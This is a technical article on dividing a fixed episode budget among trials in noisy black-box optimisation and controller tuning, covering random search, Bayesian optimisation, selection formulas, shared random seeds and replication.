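# Trial count, episodes per trial, parallelism and early stopping in noisy black-box optimisation

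## What is being traded off when a policy is tuned by trial and error?

A policy, which control engineers call a controller, is a rule that turns what a system observes into what it does next. Most policies depend on numbers that somebody has to choose, such as the gains of a feedback loop or the learning rate of the algorithm that trains a neural network. Tuning is the search for good values of these numbers. When no usable formula links the values to performance, the tuner has to run the policy with different values and compare the scores. This is black-box optimisation, which *Google Vizier* (Golovin, Solnik and colleagues, 2017), a paper on Google's internal tuning service, defines as the search for the best value of a function with a limited budget of evaluations and no other information about the function. The approach is common on real machines. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for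 Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 hardware studies that used one family of such algorithms.

Every run takes time, and two runs of the same policy rarely return the same score. A tuner therefore has to decide how many settings to try, how carefully to measure each, how many to run at once, and when to stop one early, all within the same fixed amount of computing.

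### A controller and 1,000 episodes

The tutorial by Stenger and colleagues uses a cart that carries a hinged pendulum as its example. The controller has to keep the pendulum upright while the cart follows a target position that jumps three times in 30 seconds. Its command is the sum of four state variables, each multiplied by its own gain. Stenger and colleagues tune only one gain, for illustration, but suppose that all four are tuned and that the tuner may run the cart 1,000 times. Four parameters is a realistic number, though a small one. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), controller tuning often involves a few to several tens of parameters, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning policies contain.

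A *setting*, which many papers call a "configuration", is one choice of values for the four gains. An *episode* is one complete run of the controller, here 30 seconds long, and it returns one score. A *trial* is the evaluation of one setting over one or more episodes. A *replication* is another evaluation of a setting that already has a score. The *budget* is the total number of episodes the tuner may run, here 1,000.

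The *noise* is the part of a score that changes from one episode to the next although the setting stays the same. Random starting positions and disturbances produce it. If $v(\theta)$ is the true value of setting $\theta$, meaning its average score over endlessly many episodes, then one episode returns

$$y = v(\theta) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $m$ independent episodes has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the error takes four times as many episodes. In the example, let higher scores be better and let $\sigma$ be 20 points.

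The accounting is simple. With $n$ trials of $m$ episodes each, and a set-up cost per trial worth $c$ episodes, the budget is

$$B = n\,(m + c).$$

The set-up overhead $c$ covers whatever a new setting requires before its first episode, such as loading a simulator or recalibrating a rig. If trials differ in length, as they do when some stop early, the budget is the sum of $m_i + c$ over the trials. The table gives some ways to use 1,000 episodes.

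| Episodes per trial | Trials without set-up cost | Trials if set-up costs 5 episodes | Standard error of a trial's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 166 | 20 points |
| 10 | 100 | 66 | 6.3 points |
| 50 | 20 | 18 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 2.0 points |

Set-up costs weigh most on short trials. At one episode per trial, five sixths of the spending in the third column goes on set-up.

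To compare the rows, one needs a measure of how well the search ended. *Simple regret* is the gap between the true value of the setting that the search returns, $\hat\theta$, and that of the best possible setting, $\theta^*$. (Golovin and colleagues call it the optimality gap.) It splits into two parts:

$$v(\theta^*) - v(\hat\theta) = \big[v(\theta^*) - \max_i v(\theta_i)\big] + \big[\max_i v(\theta_i) - v(\hat\theta)\big].$$

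Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ settings can lose performance in two ways. The first loss comes from not having tried a better setting, and more trials reduce it. The second comes from trying a good setting but picking a worse one that got a luckier score. More episodes per trial reduce this second loss, while more trials make it more likely that some worse setting gets a lucky score. When the total number of episodes is fixed, using more of them to reduce one loss leaves fewer to reduce the other.

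Published experiments vary widely on this scale. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) tunes 12 parameters of a controller that lands a simulated spacecraft. Each search makes 400 evaluations, each averaged over 50 terrains, for a total of 20,000 episodes. Every evaluation in a search uses the same 50 terrains, so no controller gets easier ground than another, but the search can still favour a controller that happens to suit those 50.

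### Total compute and elapsed time

Running 1,000 episodes of 30 seconds each takes 8 hours and 20 minutes on a single cart, but ten carts, or ten copies of a simulator, can finish in 50 minutes. Parallelism shortens the wait without changing the total number of episodes, whereas ending poor trials early reduces that total. A tuner who rents machines by the hour may care mostly about the total, while one with idle machines and a deadline may care mostly about the elapsed time.

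The ten carts can run ten episodes of one setting at the same time, in which case the tuner makes the same decisions as before, only sooner. Or they can run ten settings at once, but then the tuner has to choose all ten before any has returned a score, so an algorithm that learns from earlier scores has less to learn from at each choice.

The optimiser's own calculations also take time, and for some algorithms this time is substantial, depending on how they choose settings. *Taking the GP Out of the Loop* (Bafna, Jadhav and Sweet, 2025) studies problems where evaluations are fast and plentiful and the calculation between them becomes the bottleneck.

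### Three ways to choose the settings

Random search draws every setting independently and uniformly from the allowed ranges. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, call it "embarrassingly parallel" because no trial needs the result of another. The tuner can also stop at any time and keep the best setting so far. However, random search has to evaluate a relatively large number of settings to find a good one. The size of this disadvantage depends on the number of parameters. Golovin and colleagues compared several optimisers on standard test functions and gave random search twice as many draws as the others. Even so, it was highly competitive only when there were more than about 16 parameters. With four gains to tune, there is a good case for an algorithm that uses earlier results to choose the next setting.

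Bayesian optimisation is such an algorithm. As Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes it, the search begins with a few settings spread over the allowed ranges and fits a surrogate to their scores, that is, a statistical model of how the score depends on the setting. The surrogate's predictions determine the next setting; its score goes into the data, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It treats the unknown values at any collection of settings as jointly normal, with a covariance function $k$ that makes nearby settings strongly correlated, so that a score at one setting also carries information about its neighbours. With a prior mean of zero and a vector $\mathbf{y}$ of average scores from the trials so far, the prediction for a setting $\theta$ has mean and variance

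$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbf{k}^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \mathbf{N})^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad s^2(\theta) = k(\theta,\theta) - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(\mathbf{K} + \mathbf{N})^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

Here $\mathbf{K}$ holds the covariances among the settings already tried, $\mathbf{k}$ holds their covariances with $\theta$, and $\mathbf{N}$ is a diagonal matrix of noise variances, with entry $\sigma^2/m$ for an average of $m$ episodes. The noise term limits how far a trial moves the prediction. Suppose only one setting has been tried, and true values vary between settings with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same as the noise in one episode's score. One episode that scores 30 points above the prior mean raises the prediction for that setting by 15 points, while ten episodes with the same average raise it by about 27.

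An acquisition function uses the predictions to choose the next setting to try. The most common one is expected improvement, the average amount by which the next observation should beat the best score so far. It is large where the predicted mean or the uncertainty is high, so the search divides its effort between refining good regions and exploring unknown ones. The original formula assumes exact scores. When scores are noisy, the best value so far is unknown, and Frazier notes that users typically substitute the highest predicted mean among the settings already tried.

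Adding trials also increases the optimiser's own computation. Bafna and colleagues explain that the optimiser refits a Gaussian process at every iteration, and that the computation per fit grows with the cube of the number of observations, or roughly the square in modern implementations. One fit to 1,000 single-episode trials therefore takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as one fit to 100 ten-episode averages. Golovin and colleagues report that Vizier uses Gaussian processes by default only for searches of under a thousand trials.

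An evolution strategy keeps a probability distribution over settings instead of a model of the scores. In each round, it draws a group of settings from the distribution, scores and ranks them, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best of the group. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a widely used version that Franceschi and colleagues include among their population-based methods, also adapts the shape of the distribution, stretching it along directions that have recently led to better scores. Because the update uses only the ranking, noise does harm only when it changes the order of the group. In the cart example, with groups of eight settings, the budget allows 125 rounds at one episode per setting but only 12 at ten episodes per setting.

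### Two meanings of a longer trial

In the cart example, a longer trial means more episodes of a fixed controller. The true value $v(\theta)$ doesn't change between episodes, so the running average fluctuates around it by less and less, with no trend. *BeBOP* (Styrud, Mayr et al., 2023) tuned robot manipulation programs in this way. It ran each setting for three episodes, then for more, up to 20, as long as the setting's estimated probability of beating the best so far stayed above 5 percent. On the cart's budget, such a rule would allow 50 to 333 trials, depending on how quickly it ruled out poor settings.

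In much of machine learning, a trial is a training run, and a longer trial means more training. The policy changes during the run, and its scores trace a *learning curve*. An early score measures the policy at that moment, but the tuner wants to know how good it will be at the end. One setting might reach 150 points after a million training steps and stay there, while another has only 90 at that point but later climbs to 180. Even error-free scores at a million steps would favour the wrong setting. With a fixed controller, by contrast, a lead that later disappears was due to noise.

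How long such a trial should be depends on how fast training progresses. *An Empirical Study on the Computation Budget of Co-Optimization of Robot Design* (2024) covers searches for a robot's body together with its controller. A preliminary experiment compared six numbers of controller evaluations per candidate body, with 40 repetitions of each. The best number was 64 in one environment and 128 in another.

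A stopping rule that works for one kind of trial can fail for the other. Judging each trial by its best score so far is sensible on a rising learning curve, but it favours lucky trials when the scores are raw episode scores from a fixed controller. The best of ten normal draws lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 31 points in the cart example. Conversely, a rule that treats the early scores of a training run as samples of its final value eliminates settings that learn slowly but end well.

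Stenger, Scheurenberg and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Early Stopping Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* when they wanted to cut controller episodes short. An existing method, freeze-thaw Bayesian optimisation, stops training runs early, but it assumes that the loss decays exponentially and that a paused run can resume at any point. The accumulating cost of a controller episode need not decay exponentially, and the second assumption does not hold in their setting, so they designed their own rule. The difference is easy to miss in software, because the same function call reports both kinds of score. The documentation of Optuna, an open-source tuning library, addresses it in the entry for a stopping rule that compares two settings instance by instance. That rule accepts raw scores, which need not converge. To use Optuna's other rules on the same problem, the user has to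 report something like a running average.

### The quantities in a published study

Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, trained policies for simulated penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a computer network to find weaknesses. They compared five variants of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and tuned each with 250 trials. Each trial was one training run of at most 5 million steps with a particular choice of learning rate, batch size and similar quantities. After every million steps, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes on freshly generated networks and used the mean reward as its score. From the second evaluation, a median stopping rule could end a trial that compared badly with earlier trials at the same point.

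By the budget identity, each variant could use at most 250 trials × 5 million steps, or 1.25 billion training steps. Trials could stop as early as their second evaluation, after 2 million steps, so the actual total was between 500 million and 1.25 billion. This design involves both meanings of length. The 100 episodes measure a fixed policy and cut the episode noise to a tenth, while the million steps between evaluations change the policy.

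The study also contains a source of noise that the cart lacks. Simon and colleagues left the random seeds free during the search, so a second training run with the same setting would have produced a somewhat different policy. If $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_e$ that between episodes, the variance of a final score is

$$\sigma_r^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{100}.$$

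More evaluation episodes reduce only the second term. Reducing the first requires more training runs, each of up to 5 million steps. Simon and colleagues repeated training only after the search, when they retrained each variant's winning setting on five new seeds. This took up to 25 million steps per variant, or 2 percent of the 1.25 billion-step ceiling. Under the same ceiling, they could have tried 50 settings with five training runs each. Whether that would have been better depends on how large $\sigma_r$ is compared with the differences between settings, which a search with one run per setting doesn't measure directly.

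## With a fixed number of episodes, how many trials should there be?

The penetration-testing study could have tried 250 settings with one training run each or 50 settings with five runs each. In the simplest kind of search, a short calculation settles such a choice. The tuner draws $n$ settings at random, runs each for $m$ episodes without changing the plan along the way, and returns the setting with the highest average score. If setting up a trial uses none of the total $B$, then $nm = B$, so choosing $n$ also fixes $m$.

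### The selection formula

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *Determining the Optimal Sampling Set Size for Random Search*, analysed this search by assuming that the true values of randomly drawn settings are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and that the noise in one episode's score is normal with standard deviation $e$. Values here are relative to the mean across settings, so an average setting has value zero. A randomly drawn setting's average score over $m$ episodes then has variance $s^2 + e^2/m$.

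Let $E(n)$ be the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of the $n$ averages has expected value

$$E(n)\sqrt{s^2 + e^2/m}.$$

Part of that is luck. If a setting has average score $\bar y$, its expected true value is only

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2/m}\,\bar y.$$

The same shrinkage applies to the winner, because once a setting's own average is known, the other settings' scores carry no further information about it. Multiplying the two expressions gives the selection formula:

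$$\text{expected true value of the winner} = s\,E(n)\,\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2/m}}.$$

The factor $E(n)$ represents the benefit of trying many settings. It grows very slowly, from 1.54 for 10 settings to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates it as $(0.2069\ln\ln n + 0.942)^4$. The square root represents the benefit of measuring carefully. It is the correlation between a setting's average score and its true value, which is close to 0 when the averages are mostly noise and close to 1 when they are nearly exact.

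For the penetration-testing example, let $e$ be the standard deviation between training runs, and suppose the settings are drawn at random and every run goes to its full length. By the formula, 50 settings with five runs each are then better than 250 settings with one run each if $e$ is more than about 0.9 times $s$, and worse if it is less.

### A thousand episodes

The table applies the formula to 1,000 episodes with $s = 1$. The last column counts the set-up of each trial as 10 extra episodes, which reduces the number of trials to $1{,}000/(m + 10)$, rounded down.

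| Episodes per trial | Trials | $E(n)$ | Correlation, $e = 3$ | Winner's true value, $e = 3$ | Winner's true value, $e = 0.5$ | Winner's true value, $e = 3$, with set-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 2.90 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.75 | 0.60 | 1.64 | 2.68 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.73 | 1.82 | 2.48 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.25 | 0.83 | 1.87 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| 30 | 33 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 1.83 | 2.07 | 1.72 |
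| 50 | 20 | 1.87 | 0.92 | 1.72 | 1.86 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 1.54 | 1.42 |

With $e = 3$, one episode per trial is a poor plan. It tests 1,000 settings, but the scores are so noisy that the winner is little better than the best of three or four settings measured exactly. A hundred episodes per trial is also inefficient, because it leaves only 10 trials. The best plan is about 53 trials of 19 episodes each, though anything from about 30 to 100 trials comes within roughly 3 percent of the maximum. In the cart example, where one episode has a noise of 20 points, $e = 3s$ means that true values vary between settings by about 6.7 points. The best plan then returns a controller about 12 points better than the average setting, compared with about 7 points better for single episodes.

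With $e = 0.5$, one episode per trial is best. A single score already has a correlation of 0.89 with the true value, so repeating a setting would help less than trying new ones. Between these cases, when $e = s$, three or four episodes per trial are best.

Zhu and colleagues turned the formula into an explicit expression for the best number of trials, using a fitted approximation to $E(n)$. They tested it in 18 combinations of budget, spread and noise against an exhaustive search that simulated each candidate plan 100,000 times. Its plans came within 0.6 percent of the best simulated ones. Fixed rules of thumb could do much worse. Setting the number of trials to the square root of the budget lost between 0 and 36 percent, depending on the combination, and giving every setting a single episode lost up to 72 percent. Running half or double the best number of trials loses little, but being off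 by a factor of ten loses much more.

The best plan depends on the three quantities only through

$$C = \frac{B s^2}{e^2},$$

which Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models*, call the capacity. They were studying how people divide limited attention between options, but their model leads to the same formula. For large $C$, the best number of trials approximately solves $n \ln n = C$. This means that nearly all of a larger budget should go to additional settings, while the episodes per trial grow only with the logarithm of $n$. In the table's first case $C$ is 111 and the approximation gives 32 trials instead of 53, which costs little because of the flat top. For very small $C$, the best number of trials is five, whatever the distribution of true values. The reason is that when noise swamps everything, the correlation falls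 in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and $E(n)/\sqrt{n}$ is largest at $n = 5$. Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote also searched numerically for plans that give some settings more time than others and found none better than an even split, provided that the tuner sees no scores until the end.

Nobody knows $s$ and $e$ beforehand, but a pilot of 20 random settings with five episodes each can estimate them roughly. The variance of the scores within each setting estimates $e^2$, and the variance of the 20 averages estimates $s^2 + e^2/5$. In the case with $e = 3$, the estimate of $s^2$ has a standard error almost as large as $s^2$. Even so, misjudging $s^2$ by a factor of two leads to about 34 or 87 trials, and either plan loses only around 2 percent.

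### Set-up costs

Set-up takes up a larger share of a short trial, so it favours longer ones. *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (Dai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) mentions set-up as a natural reason to repeat experimental conditions. When set-up is included, in the last column of the table, the best length rises from about 19 episodes to somewhere between 20 and 30, and the winner's value falls from 1.87 to 1.73. The best plan changes little because trials were already long compared with the set-up.

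The effect is larger when noise is low. With $e = 0.5$ and the same set-up time, single-episode trials give 2.21, while trials of three or four episodes give 2.31. Recalibrating the rig takes as long as ten episodes, so two or three further episodes add relatively little time and are worth running even if one score would nearly be enough.

### Scores with other distributions

Real performance often has an upper limit. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, and once several settings are near that, trying more gains almost nothing. The formula doesn't account for this because it uses normal distributions, which have no upper limit, so another setting always has some chance of being extremely good. *A Simulation Study on Sampling and Selecting under Fixed Computing Budget* (Lee and Chew, 2003) compared ways of dividing 10,000 simulation runs among 100 to 10,000 settings. When the noise in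 one run was as large as the spread in true values, 2,000 settings with five runs each did best if the true values were normally distributed, but 100 settings with 100 runs each did best if they were uniformly distributed between two limits.

The shape of the noise can matter even more. The table below gives the average simple regret, in units of $s$, from experiments by Lee and Chew in which the true values were uniformly distributed and the noise in a single run was five times their spread. Picking a setting at random gives an average regret of 1.73.

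| Noise in one run | 100 settings, 100 runs each | 10,000 settings, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|
| Long tail of bad luck, good luck limited | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Uniform between two limits | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Normal | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Long tail of good luck, bad luck limited | 0.26 | 1.57 |

If noise can raise a score only up to a limit, and runs often come close to that limit, the highest scores can only come from good settings that also had a lucky run. Trying as many settings as possible then works extremely well, even with heavy noise. If the noise has a long upper tail instead, the top score mostly identifies the luckiest run, and choosing the best of 10,000 single runs is hardly better than choosing a setting at random. The advantage of single runs also depends on the limit being sharp, and averaging makes it less sharp. With uniform noise and normally distributed true values, five runs per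 setting did worse than either one or a hundred.

A tuner can often guess which case applies. If a robot performs at its usual level unless something goes wrong, good luck can raise its score only by a limited amount. A game score that occasionally doubles because of a lucky event has a long upper tail, so the task needs more episodes per trial than the formula suggests.

The formula also assumes that all settings are equally noisy. When some are noisier than others, giving every setting the same number of episodes favours the noisier ones, because they are more likely to produce the top average by chance. Dai and colleagues make the number of episodes proportional to a setting's noise variance, so that every average is about equally precise. A setting with three times the standard deviation then gets nine times as many episodes.

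### When very good settings are rare

In a bandit problem, a learner chooses among options, called arms, and gets a noisy reward each time it tries one. In tuning, the arms are settings and each try is an episode. If there are few enough arms to try them all, the tuner only has to tell them apart. *Successive halving* does this in rounds, dropping the worse half of the arms each time. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) proves that with $n$ arms and $B$ episodes, the simple regret of successive halving is at most of order $\sqrt{n/B}$. Simple regret is the gap in mean reward between the chosen arm and the best of the $n$ arms, so the bound does not cover the loss when better settings are not among the $n$.

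*Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) treats both losses together. The learner can always draw another arm at random, and the probability that a random arm's value is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible is roughly $\epsilon^\beta$, so good arms are rarer when $\beta$ is larger. With $\beta = 1$, one draw in a hundred comes within 0.01 of the best, while with $\beta = 6$, only one in a million comes within 0.1.

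For a policy with $d$ parameters, $\beta$ is often about $d/2$. Near a smooth peak, performance falls with the square of the distance from the peak, so the settings that perform within $\epsilon$ of the maximum fill a region whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ and whose volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$. A policy with four gains as its parameters then has $\beta = 2$, and one with twelve parameters has $\beta = 6$.

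The best non-adaptive plan follows from a balancing argument that Glynn (2011), in *Limit Theorems for Random Search*, sets out. Among $n$ random settings, the closest to the peak lies at a distance of order $n^{-1/d}$ and therefore falls short by order $n^{-2/d}$. The noise in an average of $m$ episodes is of order $m^{-1/2}$. Neither error should dominate, and setting them equal with $nm = B$ gives

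$$n \propto B^{d/(d+4)}, \qquad m \propto B^{4/(d+4)}, \qquad \text{error} \propto B^{-2/(d+4)}.$$

For four parameters, trials and episodes per trial should both grow as the square root of the budget, and halving the error takes 16 times as many episodes. For twelve parameters, most of the growth should go to new trials, and halving the error takes 256 times as many episodes. The normal model resembles the case of very many parameters, in that nearly all the growth goes to new trials. With two parameters, values near the peak are uniformly distributed, and the number of trials should grow as the cube root of the budget. Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote found the same exponent numerically for uniform values.

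These plans are deliberately simple. Chia and Glynn present the rates in *Limit Theorems for Simulation-based Optimization* as a baseline for more intelligent algorithms. Carpentier and Valko's method shows how much can be gained by using early scores to choose where later episodes go. It draws on the order of $B^{\beta/2}$ settings if $\beta$ is below 2, and close to order $B$ otherwise, and gives each one episode. It then repeatedly picks the setting with the highest optimistic estimate (its average plus an allowance for uncertainty) and doubles that setting's number of episodes. At the end it returns the setting with the most episodes.

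Its simple regret shrinks as $B^{-1/2}$ when $\beta$ is below 2 and, up to logarithmic factors, as $B^{-1/\beta}$ when $\beta$ is 2 or more. Halving the regret therefore takes about 4 times the budget instead of 16 with four parameters, and about 64 times instead of 256 with twelve. Carpentier and Valko also prove that no algorithm, adaptive or not, can do essentially better in this model. The limit applies to methods that draw settings blindly and ignore their positions in the parameter space. It does not apply to a surrogate, which uses one setting's score to predict the scores of its neighbours. This is a strong argument for model-based search when there are more than a few parameters and performance is smooth.

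### The same calculation in plant breeding

Plant breeders have faced this trade-off for decades. A field has a fixed number of plots, and the breeder can sow many candidate lines once or fewer lines several times. Bos (1983) derived the best number of replications for this case in *The optimum number of replications when testing lines or families*. The selection formula is a version of the breeder's equation. According to *Statistics and data science unlock the predictive power of quantitative genetics*, genetic gain in that equation depends on selection intensity, accuracy, genetic variance and the length of a breeding cycle. In tuning, $E(n)$ is the selection intensity, the correlation is the accuracy, and $s^2$ takes the place of the genetic variance.

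The best number of trials depends partly on how many candidates are kept, and breeders usually keep many while a tuner keeps one. In *Optimizing the number of progenies and replications in plant breeding experiments*, da Silva Filho calculated when a second replication increases the gain from a fixed number of plots, and checked the thresholds with 2,000 simulations per scenario. The result depends on heritability, which for a single plot is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. For a breeder with 600 plots who wants to keep 30 lines, sowing 300 lines twice gives the larger gain at a heritability of 0.35, while sowing 600 lines once is better at 0.5. If the number of lines kept is more than 18.5 percent of the number of plots, a second replication never increases the gain, however noisy the plots are. A tuner who wants a single winner out of hundreds selects much more intensely, so replication helps at noise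 levels where a breeder would do without it.

Even the best plan has sharply diminishing returns. *Optimal Replication in Selection Experiments* (1996) found that the value of a selection experiment rises only with the logarithm of the number of plots, and the selection formula behaves almost the same way. With $s = 1$ and $e = 3$, the best plan yields about 1.13 for 100 episodes, 1.87 for 1,000 and 2.55 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds roughly 0.7. Reducing the noise can therefore help more than running more episodes.

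Lorenz (2013), in *Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection*, notes that breeders who select using genetic markers should put more of their resources into additional lines, because each gene variant occurs in many lines, so testing different lines already replicates it. A surrogate shares information between neighbouring settings in much the same way, so the plans in this section probably replicate too much for model-based search.

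### Shared random seeds

In a simulator, using the same list of $m$ random seeds for every trial can reduce the noise in comparisons without adding episodes. The simulator generates its random events from the seed, so every setting faces the same starting positions and disturbances. Simulation researchers call this method *common random numbers*.

It helps because part of the noise affects all settings alike. The score of setting $\theta$ on seed $z$ is

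$$y = v(\theta) + a(z) + b(\theta, z),$$

where $a(z)$ is the general easiness of the seed and $b(\theta,z)$ is how well this particular setting happens to suit it. With shared seeds, $a(z)$ raises or lowers every average by the same amount and drops out of the ranking. If it accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the noise variance, and $b$ is independent from one setting to the next, the selection formula still holds with $e^2(1-\rho)$ in place of $e^2$. In the case with $e = 3$ and 1,000 episodes, $\rho = 0.8$ raises the winner's expected true value from 1.87 to 2.35. The best plan becomes five or six episodes per trial instead of 19. Without shared seeds, even 10,000 episodes would bring the winner only slightly higher, to 2.55.

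The gain depends on keeping the random events aligned. If a simulator draws a new random number whenever the cart changes direction, two controllers that turn at different moments soon face different disturbances, even with the same seed. Generating all disturbances before the episode starts avoids this. Real hardware has no seeds to share, but an operator can still give every setting the same starting positions. The gain may be small in training runs, because slightly different learning rates can quickly make two runs with the same seed diverge from each other.

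The remaining term, $b(\theta,z)$, can mislead the search, because a setting may win only by suiting the $m$ seeds on the list. With independent seeds, rerunning the winner would probably reveal this, since the new seeds would be unlikely to favour it in the same way. With the same seeds, the simulator returns the same inflated score each time, so the result looks free of noise. This harms random search no more than ordinary luck does, but an algorithm that keeps refining its best setting can end up fitting the peculiarities of the list instead of finding real improvements. The spacecraft-landing searches ran this risk with their 50 fixed terrains.

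The tuner can limit this by using a longer list of seeds, or by keeping the seeds the same within a group of trials and changing them for the next group. Either way, the tuner should test the winner on new seeds before trusting its score. Spreading a trial's episodes over as many different conditions as possible also helps. For a policy, one episode on each of ten terrains is usually more informative than ten episodes on one terrain. Classic studies of how to divide a fixed number of plots in crop field trials similarly recommended more locations or years and fewer replicates at each, according to *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding*. It is less clear how shared seeds change the rates in the previous subsections, and Glynn listed this question as an extension still to be worked out.

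### 1,000 or 5,000 simulations per evaluation

Richter, Friede and Rahnenführer (2021), in *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian Optimization*, varied the number of replications in a realistic search. They searched for the best design of a two-stage drug study that tests four doses, drops some after the first stage and continues with the rest. Each setting combined a rule for choosing the doses, at most one threshold for that rule, and the share of patients in the first stage. Its score was the statistical power, estimated as the fraction of simulated drug studies that detected an effect of at least one of two selected doses. Each simulated study corresponds to one episode here.

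Richter and colleagues used 1,000 simulated studies per setting in most of their experiments. For one scenario with 2,000 patients, they also used 5,000 and repeated every search 100 times. Each search tested 116 settings with Bayesian optimisation and 1,350 with an exhaustive grid. They then re-evaluated each winning setting with new simulations.

For Bayesian optimisation, the median power of the winners was nearly identical at 1,000 and 5,000 simulations per setting. The additional simulations greatly reduced the spread between repeated searches and narrowed the differences between the search methods. Running time grew in proportion to the number of simulations, so a search that took about 3.7 hours on a single processor core with 1,000 simulations would take around 18 hours with 5,000.

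One would expect a flat median when noise is already low. At a power of 90 percent, an estimate from 1,000 simulations has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, and 5,000 simulations reduce it to 0.4. Many designs near the optimum also had almost the same power, so picking the wrong one lost little power. Richter and colleagues give some of the credit to their optimiser picking its winner by the surrogate's prediction, which smooths out part of the noise, instead of by the raw score.

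The two versions had different budgets. Both tried 116 settings, but the first used 116,000 simulations and the second 580,000. With the larger budget, the tuner could have tried 580 settings at 1,000 simulations each, but this would probably have gained little, because the search made no substantial progress after about 80 settings. In this scenario, 1,000 simulations per setting were enough for a typical run, and the main reason to use 5,000 was to protect against an unlucky one.

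## When should a Bayesian optimiser repeat a setting instead of trying a new one?

A Bayesian optimiser needs fewer repeats than random search because its surrogate uses every episode to improve its predictions for neighbouring settings too. Trying a new setting close to an old one therefore also partly re-measures the old one, so an exact repeat is worthwhile only if it has some other advantage.

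### A neighbour as a partial repeat

The first section gave formulas for the surrogate's prediction $\mu(\theta)$ and its variance $s^2(\theta)$. Binois and Larson (2025), in *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions*, use an equivalent form that shows the effect of one more trial. If the tuner runs setting $\theta'$ for $m$ episodes and their average is $\bar y$, the prediction and variance at any setting $\theta$ become

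$$\mu_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \mu(\theta) + \frac{k_n(\theta,\theta')}{s^2(\theta') + \sigma^2/m}\,\big[\bar y - \mu(\theta')\big], \qquad s^2_{\text{new}}(\theta) = s^2(\theta) - \frac{k_n(\theta,\theta')^2}{s^2(\theta') + \sigma^2/m}.$$

Here $k_n(\theta,\theta')$ is the covariance between the true values of the two settings, given the trials so far. A repeat is the special case $\theta' = \theta$.

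Suppose again that true values vary between settings with a standard deviation of 20 points, the same as the noise in one episode. The tuner has run setting A once and can run one more episode, either on A or on a neighbour. The table shows the standard deviation, in points, of the surrogate's prediction at both settings after that episode.

| Neighbour's correlation with A | Second episode | Uncertainty at A | Uncertainty at the neighbour |
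|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | None | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| 0.9 | At A | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| 0.9 | At the neighbour | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | None | 14.1 | 18.7 |
| 0.5 | At A | 11.5 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | At the neighbour | 13.7 | 13.7 |

An episode at the close neighbour reduces the variance at A by about three quarters as much as a repeat would, and it gives the surrogate more information about the neighbour. If the correlation is 0.5, the neighbour reduces the variance at A by only a fifth as much as a repeat. A repeat also changes the prediction at A more. If A's first score was 30 points above the prior mean, the surrogate predicts 15 points above it. A second score 10 points above the prior mean lowers that prediction to 13.3 if it comes from a repeat, and to 14.0 if it comes from the close neighbour.

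The effect accumulates across settings. If there are ten settings and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, ten episodes at A leave an uncertainty of 6.0 points at A and 10.3 points at each of the other nine. One episode at each setting leaves 8.3 points at all ten, which is better unless there is already a particular reason to learn about A.

A Bayesian optimiser needs a separate rule for replication, because with continuous parameters it will otherwise hardly ever repeat a setting exactly. Moosbauer (2018), in *Noisy Bayesian Optimization for Model Selection in Machine Learning*, points out that even a version of expected improvement designed for noisy scores returns to an old setting with probability zero. Expected improvement also has no natural way to choose the number of episodes, because it uses only the scores already observed.

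*Replication or exploration?* (2017) derives an exact rule for when to repeat a setting if the aim is a surrogate that is accurate over the whole range of settings. The rule is to repeat when the best possible repeat would reduce the average predictive variance more than the best possible new setting would. However, a tuner doesn't need accurate predictions for bad settings, so this rule can use episodes on settings that don't help improve the final policy.

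### What exact repeats add

One advantage of repeats is that they reduce the computation needed to fit the surrogate for a given number of episodes. *NeST-BO* (2025) includes a proof that a Gaussian process gives the same predictions whether it receives all the repeated scores or only their averages, since the differences between repeats are pure noise. The computation therefore depends on the number of distinct settings, not the number of episodes. In *Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* (2026), building the surrogate took substantially longer without replication. That study fitted simulators to data instead of searching for a best setting, but the surrogate's arithmetic is the same.

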